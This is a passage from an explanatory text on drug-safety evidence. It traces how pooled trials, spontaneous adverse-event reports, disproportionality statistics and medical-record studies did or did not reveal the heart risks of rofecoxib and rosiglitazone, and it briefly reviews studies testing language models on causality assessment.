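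The next step is to measure the effect within each trial. If $a$ of the $n_1$ patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, and $c$ of the $n_0$ patients in the comparison group did, the logarithm of the relative risk and its approximate variance are

$$y=\ln\frac{a/n_1}{c/n_0},\qquad v=\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{c}-\frac{1}{n_0}$$

In VIGOR, 20 of 4,047 patients on rofecoxib and 4 of 4,029 on naproxen had heart attacks, so $y$ is about 1.6 and $v$ about 0.3. Most of that variance comes from the small number of heart attacks on naproxen. Even a trial with thousands of patients therefore gives an imprecise estimate if few of them have heart attacks. The formula fails if one group has no events, so Jüni and colleagues added half an event to each cell in those cases. They left out comparisons with no heart attacks in either group.

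The pooled estimate is a weighted average in which precise trials count for more:

$$\hat{y}=\frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect across trials. The rofecoxib trials showed no sign of such variation, so each weight was close to $1/v_i$.

This method compares patients only with others in the same trial, and it gave a pooled relative risk of 2.24. In total, there were 52 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 12 in the comparison groups. That fourfold difference overstates the risk because many trials had two or three rofecoxib groups and only one comparison group, so more people were taking rofecoxib.

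Finally, the analyst puts the trials in date order and recalculates the pooled result after adding each one. Jüni and colleagues dated each trial by the earliest of its submission to the FDA, presentation at a major conference, or publication. The P value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if rofecoxib had no effect.

| Data included | Patients | Heart attacks | P value |
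|---|---|---|---|
| Trials before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| VIGOR added | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| Study 090 added | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| Everything to the end of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
| Everything to the end of 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

The relative risk was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) at the end of 2000 and 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) a year later.

### How much of the result came from VIGOR

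The pooled trials showed no sign of increased heart attack risk before VIGOR, which supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks counted by the end of 2000. VIGOR alone has a P value of about 0.003, lower than the pooled analysis ever reached, so pooling did not make the case against rofecoxib statistically stronger. The other trials could still add evidence from patients who were not being compared with people on naproxen.

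That evidence was thin. Without VIGOR, the final total gives a relative risk of about 1.6, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.2. Carné and Cruz made the same criticism in 2005 in *Ten lessons to be learned from the withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)*, arguing that VIGOR was still the largest piece of evidence and that the analysis could not rule out a protective effect of naproxen.

The subgroup results, most of which Walling (2005), in *Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib*, reprinted for family doctors, help both sides.

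| Trials included | Relative risk of heart attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Rofecoxib against placebo | 1.04 (0.34–3.12) |
| Against NSAIDs other than naproxen | 1.55 (0.55–4.36) |
| Against naproxen | 2.93 (1.36–6.33) |
| Outside experts reviewed the events | 3.88 (1.88–8.02) |
| No outside review, or unclear | 0.79 (0.29–2.13) |
| Six months or longer | 2.17 (1.03–4.59) |
| Shorter than six months | 2.33 (0.90–6.03) |

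The first three rows fit Merck's naproxen hypothesis, with no excess risk over placebo and a large excess over naproxen. Jüni and colleagues attributed the pattern to chance because a test for differences between the comparison groups gave a P value of 0.41. But that test had little power. With intervals this wide, a direct comparison of the placebo and naproxen results would miss a true threefold difference nearly two-thirds of the time. The placebo result is also weak evidence of safety, because its interval includes a tripling of risk.

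Jüni and colleagues took the gap between reviewed and unreviewed trials as a sign that the unreviewed ones had misclassified heart attacks, which would hide a real effect. That may be right, but the reviewed trials also differed in what they compared rofecoxib with. Five of the eight, including VIGOR, used naproxen. Only one of the ten unreviewed trials did, and only in an extension. The relative risks of 3.88 in reviewed trials and 2.93 against naproxen therefore come largely from the same trials. These data can't show whether the gap reflects better event-checking or protection by naproxen.

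The results by trial length were less ambiguous. They did not support Merck's statement that the first 18 months were safe, though the estimate for short trials was uncertain. The relative risk did not rise steadily with dose. It was 2.71 at 12.5 mg, 1.37 at 25 mg and 2.83 at 50 mg, all with wide confidence intervals.

Jüni and colleagues also tested the naproxen hypothesis by pooling 11 observational studies of naproxen and heart attacks. The combined estimate was 0.86 (0.75 to 0.99), a 14% reduction in risk. Even the favourable end of the interval, a 25% reduction, is far short of the 80% needed to explain VIGOR. The studies' results varied more than chance would explain, partly according to how the studies were funded. Four of the studies used the same British database, so some patients may have been counted twice.

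Merck could reply that people in ordinary practice skip doses, whereas VIGOR's patients took naproxen twice a day for months. *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?"; Moan, 2005), a response from Merck's Norwegian subsidiary, also cited the example of oestrogen taken after the menopause, which observational studies had wrongly suggested would protect the heart. Both are fair objections to treating 0.86 as exact, but they don't make an 80% reduction plausible.

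### Merck's own pooled analyses

Merck first pooled its trials in September 2000 and updated the analysis with data from March 2001, January 2002 and June 2003. It described the results in its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a paper for the agency's outside advisers. The analysis covered trials of at least four weeks and grew from about 28,000 patients to more than 32,000. Merck combined heart attacks, strokes, fatal bleeding, cardiovascular deaths and deaths of unknown cause into a single count, and analyzed the three kinds of comparison separately.

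| Rofecoxib compared with | September 2000 data | June 2003 data |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.84 (0.51–1.38) | 1.14 (0.77–1.68) |
| NSAIDs other than naproxen | 0.79 (0.40–1.55) | 0.93 (0.51–1.69) |
| Naproxen | 1.69 (1.07–2.69) | 1.61 (1.04–2.50) |

The placebo result from 2000 is the strongest evidence in Merck's defence. Its confidence interval excludes a doubling of risk, roughly the increase APPROVe later found. Jüni and colleagues had no comparable data because they limited their analysis to arthritis and similar conditions. Merck also included its Alzheimer's trials, which supplied about three-fifths of the patient-years in its placebo comparison.

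They may also have misled Merck. In their final results, 16 patients on rofecoxib and 32 on placebo had a confirmed clot-related event during the first 18 months. Nobody had good reason to think rofecoxib halved the risk of clots, so chance had probably favoured the drug during the period that reassured the company. After 18 months, there were 26 events on rofecoxib and 16 on placebo.

Merck saw this reversal in 2003. Its test for a change in relative risk over time gave a P value of 0.011. The company checked for the same pattern across all its placebo-controlled trials and found relative risks of 1.28 in the first three months, 0.80 from then to a year, and 1.37 after a year. It concluded that the reversal was due to chance. That conclusion was defensible, but the confidence interval for the relative risk after the first year extended to 2.55, so the results gave little assurance about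 long-term use.

The case for the naproxen hypothesis also weakened over time. In the first analysis, in September 2000, the gap between the placebo and naproxen results was slightly larger than chance would normally produce (P roughly 0.04). By the last analysis, in June 2003, the gap had narrowed (P about 0.25). Merck still described the results as "generally consistent" with the initial analysis.

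Jüni and colleagues suggested several reasons why Merck had missed the risk. Combining heart attacks with strokes dilutes an effect confined to heart attacks, and in their own data the relative risk of stroke was 1.02. Some of Merck's early events had received no outside review. They also suspected that Merck had merged individual patients' records without properly keeping the trials separate. Moan in turn accused Jüni and colleagues of combining data that cannot be statistically combined.

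The choice of which events to count explains less of the disagreement than either side implied. When Jüni and colleagues used a combined measure from an earlier Merck analysis, they still found a relative risk of 1.55 (1.05 to 2.29). Most of the disagreement is over whether to average the naproxen trials with the rest. Averaging them assumes that naproxen does little to protect the heart, whereas separating them allows for a large protective effect.

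### What Merck's patient records contained

A placebo-controlled analysis avoids the naproxen question. According to Medical Xpress (2009), Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues examined whether and when published and unpublished trials could have revealed the risk. They obtained Merck's records through litigation and analysed individual data from 20,152 patients in 30 placebo-controlled trials. They counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other clots.

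| Data available by | Relative rate against placebo (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) | below 0.001 |

The fall from 2.18 to 1.35 in six months shows how unreliable early estimates can be. When there are few events, a handful more or fewer can double or halve the result. From mid-2001 the estimate hardly changed, and each update mainly made it more precise.

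Merck's estimate against placebo for September 2000 was 0.84, while the Ross estimate for December was 2.18. The two probably differ partly because Ross and colleagues used the 21 trials that had finished by then, whereas Merck included interim results from the Alzheimer's trials. Merck's combined measure also left out most of the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, which is the other likely reason. In the final data from those trials, 36 people died on rofecoxib and 19 on placebo while taking their treatment or shortly afterwards, a difference that Merck acknowledged was statistically significant. The company attributed only 11 and 5 of those deaths to clots and saw no pattern among the causes that pointed to the drug.

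Researchers outside Merck and the regulators could not have done this analysis in 2001. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that six of the trials, which included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, were unpublished. Jüni and colleagues could reconstruct some unpublished results from FDA files, but they found no such data for the recent Alzheimer's and polyp trials.

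### Which events to count

Merck rejected the 2009 analysis. In *Nothing is more important than patient safety*, Rogers objected to the authors' ties to the litigation and to their method. Rogers argued that Ross and colleagues had ignored outside experts' judgments about which events were clots, included deaths from electrocution, infection and injury, and counted events that occurred long after patients stopped taking the drug.

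Counting irrelevant events makes an analysis less sensitive, but it does not usually create a false alarm. If 20 people on a drug and 10 in an equal-sized placebo group have clots, the ratio is 2.0. Counting 20 accidental deaths in each group as well lowers it to 1.33. Electrocutions could inflate the result only if, by chance, more of them happened to people on rofecoxib. Merck's insistence on expert review is also hard to reconcile with its September 2000 analysis of the Alzheimer's trials, which used investigators' unreviewed reports. The experts had judged only a few of the events by then.

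It is harder to decide whether to count events that happen after treatment ends. Merck usually counted deaths that happened on treatment, plus those from an illness that began within 14 days of the last dose. If rofecoxib promotes clots only while it is in the body, counting later events pulls the relative risk towards 1. But people often stop a drug because it is already harming them. Someone who quits because of high blood pressure and has a heart attack three weeks later is not included in an on-treatment count. If this happens more often on the drug than on placebo, the count understates the harm.

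The best practice is to follow all patients to the planned end of the trial and report events both during treatment and over the full follow-up. Merck did this for deaths in APPROVe and in one Alzheimer's trial. In its arthritis trials, it stopped following patients when they stopped treatment, so later analyses cannot include what happened to them afterward. In APPROVe, the relative increase in cardiovascular events was similar with and without the extra follow-up, which suggests that accepting Merck's objection would not have cleared the drug of the risk.

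### Repeated looks at the data

A cumulative analysis tests the data repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a drug is harmless and a company tests its data five times, raising an alarm whenever the P value is below 0.05. If the five tests used separate data, the probability of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. In a cumulative analysis, each test includes the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. For five equally spaced tests, the probability is then about 14%, still nearly three times the intended 5%.

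Sequential methods keep the total probability of a false alarm at 5% across repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. Pocock's method uses the same stricter threshold throughout. The O'Brien–Fleming method uses a very strict threshold early, when estimates are erratic, and relaxes it towards the ordinary threshold by the end.

| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far, testing at 0.05 each time | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
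|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Jüni and colleagues covered five calendar years, 1997 to 2001. With one test at the end of each year, the P value of 0.010 at the end of 2000 would have fallen below either threshold for a fourth look. Testing after every new trial would have meant 16 looks and a Pocock threshold of about 0.008, and the P value would not have fallen below that until 2001, and then only narrowly. These comparisons are rough because the thresholds assume that equal amounts of data arrive between looks, and VIGOR's data arrived all at once.

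The placebo-controlled analysis provides weaker evidence after correction for repeated looks. With four looks at the data, the Pocock threshold is 0.018, so the results from June 2001 (p = 0.05) and April 2002 (p = 0.02) would not have been significant. Only the September 2004 result, which includes APPROVe, meets the threshold. A regulator could still reasonably act on results that miss it, because these corrections are meant to limit false alarms, and missing a harm from a widely used drug can be worse than raising a false alarm.

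### Whether Merck should have withdrawn the drug earlier

Jüni and colleagues chose heart attacks as their main outcome four years after VIGOR had shown that heart attacks were the problem, and then included VIGOR in the test. No statistical threshold can correct for choosing an outcome after seeing the data. A clean test would have used VIGOR to form the hypothesis and only other trials to check it, and those trials don't settle whether the hypothesis was right.

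Carné and Cruz went further, calling cumulative meta-analysis after a withdrawal "unfair" because regulators weigh laboratory work, case reports and observational studies as well as trials. They added that a similar analysis of stomach bleeding would probably have led to the withdrawal of several older NSAIDs years earlier. Hindsight is a stronger objection to the choice of outcome than to the method of pooling trials. Merck was itself updating a pooled analysis, and either Merck or the FDA could also have counted heart attacks separately, or deaths from all causes.

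The Swedish medicines agency reviewed the data in November 2004 and sided with Merck. Moan quotes the agency as saying that no controlled data before APPROVe suggested a difference from placebo in heart attack risk, and that there had been no basis for an earlier withdrawal. For heart attacks alone, Jüni and colleagues' own figure of 1.04 against placebo is consistent with the first claim.

Their best argument was that Merck's stated reasons for the withdrawal, open questions and the availability of alternative treatments, had applied just as well years earlier. They also calculated that a relative risk of 2.24 would mean one extra heart attack a year for every 556 trial patients treated, and one for every 70 rofecoxib users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, whose background rate was eight times as high. If the true relative risk was closer to 1.4, the Tennessee figure would be about one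 in 220, which is still a high risk for a painkiller with substitutes.

By the end of 2000, the pooled trials supported a prominent warning and an urgent placebo-controlled study of heart attacks, but they did not establish that the drug was worse than placebo. The case for withdrawal became much stronger during 2001 and 2002, but only for someone who had Merck's unpublished data and chose to count all the deaths.

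### Rosiglitazone

The FDA approved rosiglitazone (Avandia), GlaxoSmithKline's drug for type 2 diabetes, in the same month as rofecoxib. Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar, and doctors hoped it would also protect the heart. A pooled analysis led to a label change before any single trial had established the drug's effect on the heart.

In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*. They searched the literature, the FDA's website and an online register of the manufacturer's trials, and chose 42 trials from 116 candidates. Each lasted more than 24 weeks, had a randomised comparison group without rosiglitazone, and reported heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. Together the trials included about 28,000 people. The odds ratio, which is nearly the same as the relative risk when events are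 rare, was 1.43 for heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98, P = 0.03) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (0.98 to 2.74, P = 0.06).

The result depended heavily on method. There were 86 heart attacks among roughly 15,600 people on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,300 in the comparison groups, so adding up the trials makes the drug look slightly safer. The excess of heart attacks on rosiglitazone appears only when the analyst compares patients within each trial, which is the correct method. Nissen and Wolski had no data on individual patients and could not check when events occurred or how doctors had diagnosed them. They also left out trials in which nobody had the event being studied. Later in 2007, George Diamond and colleagues included those trials, and the estimates fell and were no longer statistically significant.

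In 2006 the company had already given the FDA its own pooled analysis of individual patients' data, which showed a similar result, a 31% increase in events caused by poor blood flow to the heart. In July 2007 the agency's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised this risk, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. That November the FDA added the risk to the drug's boxed warning, while describing the evidence as "inconclusive". The change came less than six months after the meta-analysis was published, even though the statistical evidence was weaker than for rofecoxib, whose lesser label change took 22 months.

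In September 2010 the FDA announced a program restricting the use of rosiglitazone. New patients could receive it only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they had decided with their doctor against the main alternative, pioglitazone. European regulators suspended the drug on the same day. The FDA began lifting its restrictions in 2013, after independent experts re-reviewed the events in RECORD, a trial of about 4,400 patients, and found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard diabetes drugs.

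## Reports from doctors and patients

Merck and GlaxoSmithKline could pool their trials because each trial had recorded who took which drug and what happened to them. Regulators have no such records for most people who take a medicine. Since the 1960s they have relied heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or company describes a suspected harm outside any study. These reports arrive quickly and can cover anyone who takes the drug, including the kinds of patients that trials leave out. They are a good way to detect rare injuries but a poor way to detect a rise in a common illness, such as the heart attacks that rofecoxib caused.

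### The path of a report

In the United States, patients and doctors normally don't have to report a drug reaction, even one as serious as liver failure, but they can report it to the FDA or to the drug's company. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction to tell the FDA within 15 calendar days, even if the reaction happened abroad or the company doubts that its drug was responsible. A reaction is unexpected if the label doesn't list it or lists only a milder or less specific form. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected.

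The company sends its other reports in batches, every quarter for three years after approval and once a year after that. Once a label lists a serious reaction, a new case of it can therefore take up to 14 months to reach the FDA. For cases that arise in a study of a drug already on sale, the 15-day deadline applies only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that its drug was the cause. The company makes that decision even though it has a stake in the outcome.

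A report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022) describes how company staff check for these, decide whether the reaction is serious and unexpected, and ask the reporter for missing details. A good report also gives doses, dates, other medicines and medical history, often in a free-text narrative.

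The FDA stores the reports in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which it moved in March 2026 to a broader platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026) counted 32.8 million reports on the day AEMS opened. Nearly 2.1 million of them were from 2025, compared with 1.2 million from 2014. Almost half of all reports originated with patients and other people outside the health professions, and 38% did not give the patient's age.

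The European counterpart is EudraVigilance. Companies must send it serious cases within 15 days and other cases within 90. In 2025, it received 1.77 million reports on medicines in use, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The reports covered only about 1.13 million patients because each follow-up counts as a new report. Nearly two-thirds of the reports came from outside the European Economic Area. Companies often have to send the same case to both the American and European regulators, so the two databases overlap.

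### How a reviewer judges a case

An FDA safety reviewer who suspects a problem searches the database for similar cases, removes duplicates and reads the rest. *Trust but Verify*, by Ball, Talal and colleagues, describes the questions the reviewer asks about each patient: whether the reaction began after the patient started the drug, whether the interval was plausible, and whether another medicine or the underlying disease could explain the reaction. The reviewer then compares the whole series of cases with the label and the drug's known pharmacology.

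Experts often disagree about whether a drug caused the harm in an individual case. In an FDA study that Ball and colleagues describe, three reviewers rated reports on a five-point scale. Even after the researchers combined the five ratings into two groups, roughly "at least possible" and "unlikely or impossible to assess", all three reviewers agreed on only 61% of the reports, compared with the 25% expected if they had guessed at random.

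The most persuasive kind of case is a positive rechallenge, in which the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. Such cases are rare, and Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found evidence of a positive rechallenge in only 0.4% of FAERS cases from 2024. Doctors avoid restarting a drug that may have destroyed a patient's liver. Restarting a drug would also reveal little about whether it caused a heart attack, because stopping it doesn't undo the damage and a second attack could easily happen without it.

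### Disproportionality analysis

Reviewers cannot closely read two million reports a year, so they use statistics to decide what to examine. In disproportionality analysis, they start with a table of four counts and check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all other drugs.

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
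| Drug of interest | $a$ | $b$ |
| All other drugs | $c$ | $d$ |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds.

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)},\qquad \text{ROR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}=\frac{ad}{bc}$$

A common rule treats a drug and an event as a possible signal if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4, which roughly corresponds to a P value below 0.05. For the ROR, analysts usually require at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval that lies wholly above 1. They calculate the interval as

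$$\exp\left(\ln \text{ROR}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1d}\right)$$

These ratios are unstable when counts are small. If an analyst expects 0.01 reports of an event and one arrives, the ratio of observed to expected is 100. With Bayesian shrinkage, analysts start by assuming that most drugs are unrelated to most events, and give that assumption less weight as reports accumulate. One simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count. The single report then gives a ratio of 1.5/0.51, or about 3, while 100 reports where one was expected still give 67. To be more cautious, analysts usually then look at the lower end of an interval around the shrunken estimate.

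Many published studies use several methods. In *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis and cross-database consistency assessment of resmetirom-related adverse events*, Zhong, Hou and colleagues (2026) called a signal robust if it met the criteria of all four of their methods, two of them Bayesian. But all four methods start from the same reports, so their agreement only shows that the result does not depend on the choice of formula. Checking a second database is a better test, but it is weaker when both databases contain the same cases.

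### A liver injury and a heart attack

A hypothetical drug has a million users and 3,000 reports of all kinds, in a database with 4.5 million reports on other drugs. These proportions are realistic. *Post-marketing safety signal profile of mavacamten*, a study of a heart drug, found 2,933 reports on it among 4.5 million in about three years of FAERS data. The hypothetical drug does the same harm as the earlier ones, causing about 600 cases of liver failure a year and adding 2,000 heart attacks to the 4,000 its users would have had anyway. Doctors report 2% of the liver failures but only 0.5% of the heart attacks, because few doctors suspect the drug when a patient has a heart attack.

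| | Liver failure | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caused by the drug | 600 | 2,000 |
| Reports for this drug, out of 3,000 | 12 | 30 |
| Reports for other drugs, out of 4.5 million | 4,500 | 45,000 |
| PRR | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| ROR (95% interval) | 4.0 (2.3–7.1) | 1.0 (0.7–1.4) |

Liver failure stands out with twelve reports because the analyst would expect three. The 30 heart attack reports produce no signal. If the drug had been harmless to the heart, doctors would have sent in 20, and the PRR would have been about 0.67. The drug raised the ratio by half, to about 1, but nobody could have known that it would otherwise have been 0.67. Doctors would have had to report twice as many heart attacks for the PRR to reach 2.

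### What distorts the counts

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, a British study, cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. This can distort the PRR because reporting is uneven. If doctors reported the same share of every kind of event for every drug, the missing reports would cancel out. But doctors report the reactions they suspect a drug caused, so they tend to report a striking injury soon after the first dose of a new drug and are less likely to report a heart attack in the third year of treatment.

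Publicity has the reverse effect. A news story, a regulator's warning or a lawyer's advertisement can prompt people to report events they had never blamed on a drug, including events from years earlier. The ratio then rises even though the drug injures people no more often than before.

Publicity about one drug can also hide the harms of another, an effect analysts call masking. Suppose lawsuits over a different medicine add 13,500 reports of liver failure to the invented database. Liver failure now makes up 0.4% of reports for other drugs instead of 0.1%, and the first drug's PRR falls from 4.0 to 1.0. Its signal disappears even though its 12 cases haven't changed. Analysts who suspect masking can guard against it by repeating the calculation without the drug that dominates the reports.

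The most basic gap in the reports is the denominator, the number of people who took the drug. Humira, an injected drug for arthritis and other inflammatory diseases, had 662,612 reports in Lakhan's count, more than any other product. It has been on sale for more than 20 years and many people have taken it, so the total doesn't show how dangerous it is. The same gap affects comparisons between groups of patients. Wu, Wei and Zhang (2023), in *A real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of FDA adverse event reporting system database for upadacitinib*, found that 70% of the reports on this arthritis drug were about women and concluded that women were at higher risk. But rheumatoid arthritis is much more common in women, so most of the drug's users may have been women.

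A few well-documented reports can be convincing evidence that a drug causes an injury if the injury very rarely happens without the drug, starts soon after the first dose and returns when the patient takes the drug again. Reports cannot show how often the injury happens or whether one drug is safer than another, and a lack of reports does not show that a drug is safe. If an illness is common even among people who don't take the drug, thousands of reports may reveal little about whether the drug causes it.

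### Whether reports would have exposed rofecoxib

In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what an analyst could have seen in VigiBase and EU-ADR while rofecoxib was on sale. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, held more than nine million spontaneous reports by 2010. EU-ADR, a European project, combined seven databases of medical records covering over 30 million people.

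In VigiBase, the researchers used the EB05, the lower end of the 90% interval around a shrunken ratio, and counted a value of 2 or more as a signal. In the medical records, they compared the rate of heart attacks while people were taking rofecoxib with the rate while they were not, again using shrinkage and a threshold of 2.

| | Medical records (EU-ADR) | Spontaneous reports (VigiBase) |
|---|---|---|
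| First heart attack on rofecoxib | July–September 2000 | October–December 2003 |
| Signal | July–September 2000, relative risk 4.5 (2.84–6.72) | October–December 2004, EB05 2.94 |
| Peak | 4.8 in late 2000 | 48.5 in spring 2008 |
| Heart attacks in total | 685 | 2,422 |

On these figures, the medical records would have given a signal four years before the withdrawal, while the spontaneous reports gave one only in the quarter after it. Publicity clearly increased the later reports. About 93% of the heart attacks in VigiBase had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards, in surges in 2006 and 2008. Patadia and colleagues suggest that the official action made doctors feel supported in reporting and that lawyers may have encouraged patients to report. The EB05 of 48 in 2008 came too late to inform decisions about rofecoxib, and the number of reports made heart attacks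 caused by other drugs harder to detect.

The four-year gap is probably too large. The paper's list of search terms for VigiBase includes "acute myocardial infarction" and "silent myocardial infarction" but not "myocardial infarction", the standard term for a report that just mentions a heart attack. If the list is complete, the search missed many cases, which would help explain why it found none before late 2003. A broader search might have produced an earlier signal.

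The analysis of medical records, however, did not correct for confounding. Doctors may have given the new drug to older and sicker patients, who have more heart attacks whatever they take. The estimate fell from 4.8 in late 2000 to about 2 after 2002, close to the 1.92 later found in the randomised APPROVe trial, so much of the early excess may have come from differences in which patients got the drug first. According to the paper, analysts also usually wait six months to a year for such data, which moves the signal to 2001. The study tested only one drug and one event, and the link between them was already known. It therefore doesn't show how many harmless drugs would have crossed the same threshold, which a regulator in 2001 would have needed to know before acting.

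Even so, a signal from ordinary patients in 2001 would have been valuable. Merck attributed the VIGOR result to a protective effect of naproxen, the comparison drug. That could not have explained the result from the medical records, because that analysis compared patients who took rofecoxib with patients who did not.

### What becomes of the FDA's signals

Since 2007 the law has required the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential signals from its database. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a listing means only that the agency is evaluating a possible risk, and patients should not stop taking a drug because it is listed.

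*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the *BMJ*, traced all 603 signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them and taken action on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the label. The 78% doesn't measure the accuracy of disproportionality analysis, because FDA staff had already judged each signal worth investigating before listing it. A label change also means only that the FDA found reasonable evidence, not necessarily proof, that the drug was the cause.

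The researchers then looked for outside evidence to support 82 of the signals, all from 2014 and 2015. They found 1,712 relevant publications, but 70% were case reports or case series, which have most of the same weaknesses as spontaneous reports. Of the 76 signals the FDA had resolved, 57 had relevant published research, and at least one study supported the agency's action for 17 of them. Sentinel, the FDA's own system for analysing insurance and medical records, had published relevant assessments for only four signals, and none supported the agency's action.

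The study concluded that the FDA either relies on evidence it doesn't publish or needs to evaluate signals more thoroughly. Both may be true. But some lack of published support is expected, since a reaction that affects one user in 100,000 may be too rare for any study to confirm, and a dozen good case reports can be reasonable evidence for a warning. The lack of support is more troubling when the event is common, because the reports alone then prove little and researchers could check the signal in medical records.

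European regulators review many more potential signals than they confirm. In 2025, EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals from EudraVigilance, the literature and other sources. The agency's safety committee, PRAC, assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, of which EMA staff had validated 33 and national regulators 27. PRAC recommended new product information for 26 and continued routine monitoring for 12, and was still assessing 21 at the end of the year. From 2018 to 2025, companies sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications, only one of which became a confirmed signal. This may be because regulators found most of the real signals first, or because companies did not look very hard.

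### AI in the handling of reports

The FDA's new platform includes AI tools for digitising reports and removing personal details. Agency researchers have also built software for harder tasks. Ball and colleagues found that safety reviewers accepted a program that identifies duplicate reports because they could check each suggested match quickly. The reviewers did not trust software for assessing whether a drug had caused a reaction. They found that task hard themselves, and the software did not explain its answers well or account for what they knew from outside the report.

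Large language models now do fairly well at identifying which of a patient's several drugs most likely caused an adverse reaction. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 45 FAERS cases that experts could assess. The models chose a drug that the experts also suspected in 87 to 92% of cases. Pharmacy students did so in 87%, and the original reports in 78%. The scoring was lenient, because the experts had named two or more suspects in 28 of the cases and any of them counted as correct, but the original reports were scored the same way.

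It is harder to judge how likely a drug is to have caused a reaction. Ha and colleagues gave models from OpenAI and Google 337 pairings of a drug with a patient's reactions, and compared their ratings with a majority vote of three experts. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 80%, depending on the model and the instructions. The experts had rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten the worst result. The best-performing setup did poorly on pairs the experts rated "possible", where a reviewer most needs help. Its F1 score on those pairs, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives, was 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

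In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) divided causality assessment among four AI agents that searched the literature, checked the label, classified the evidence and wrote an assessment. On 1,562 drug-event pairs, the final ratings matched the experts' reference ratings in 79% of cases. But a junior assessor, not the agents, assigned the scores after reading the agents' output, and a junior assessor had also drafted the reference ratings. If this was the same person, as the paper's wording suggests, the agreement partly reflects that person's consistency.

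*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies and also found that models were more reliable at extracting facts from text than at open-ended clinical reasoning. One study reached an F1 score of 0.92 for finding mentions of drug reactions. Most of the studies used old data or standard test sets, so there is little evidence yet on whether these tools help reviewers find real signals sooner. Better extraction would let reviewers get through more reports, but it would not reveal the heart attacks that doctors never reported or show how many people took the drug.

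## Studies of medical and insurance records

Pharmacies, hospitals and insurers record prescriptions and illnesses even when no one suspects a connection between them. Researchers who link these records can count heart attacks that no doctor would have reported as a drug reaction, and they know how many people took the drug. But doctors choose who gets which drug, and the patient characteristics they consider may also affect who falls ill. This causes confounding, in which differences between users and non-users other than the drug itself distort the comparison.

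### Cohort, case-control and case-crossover studies

In a cohort study, researchers follow people who take a drug and people who don't, and compare how often each group falls ill. People who take a painkiller for arthritis differ in many ways from people who need no painkiller, so a better comparison group is people starting another drug for the same illness. Researchers then adjust for recorded differences, such as age, earlier illnesses and other medicines, but they can't adjust for factors missing from the records, which often include smoking, family history and aspirin bought without a prescription.

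It is possible to calculate how much a missing factor could matter. Suppose it multiplies the risk of a heart attack by $k$, and is present in a fraction $p_1$ of the drug's users and $p_0$ of the comparison group. A harmless drug would then appear to have a relative risk of

$$\frac{1+p_1(k-1)}{1+p_0(k-1)}$$

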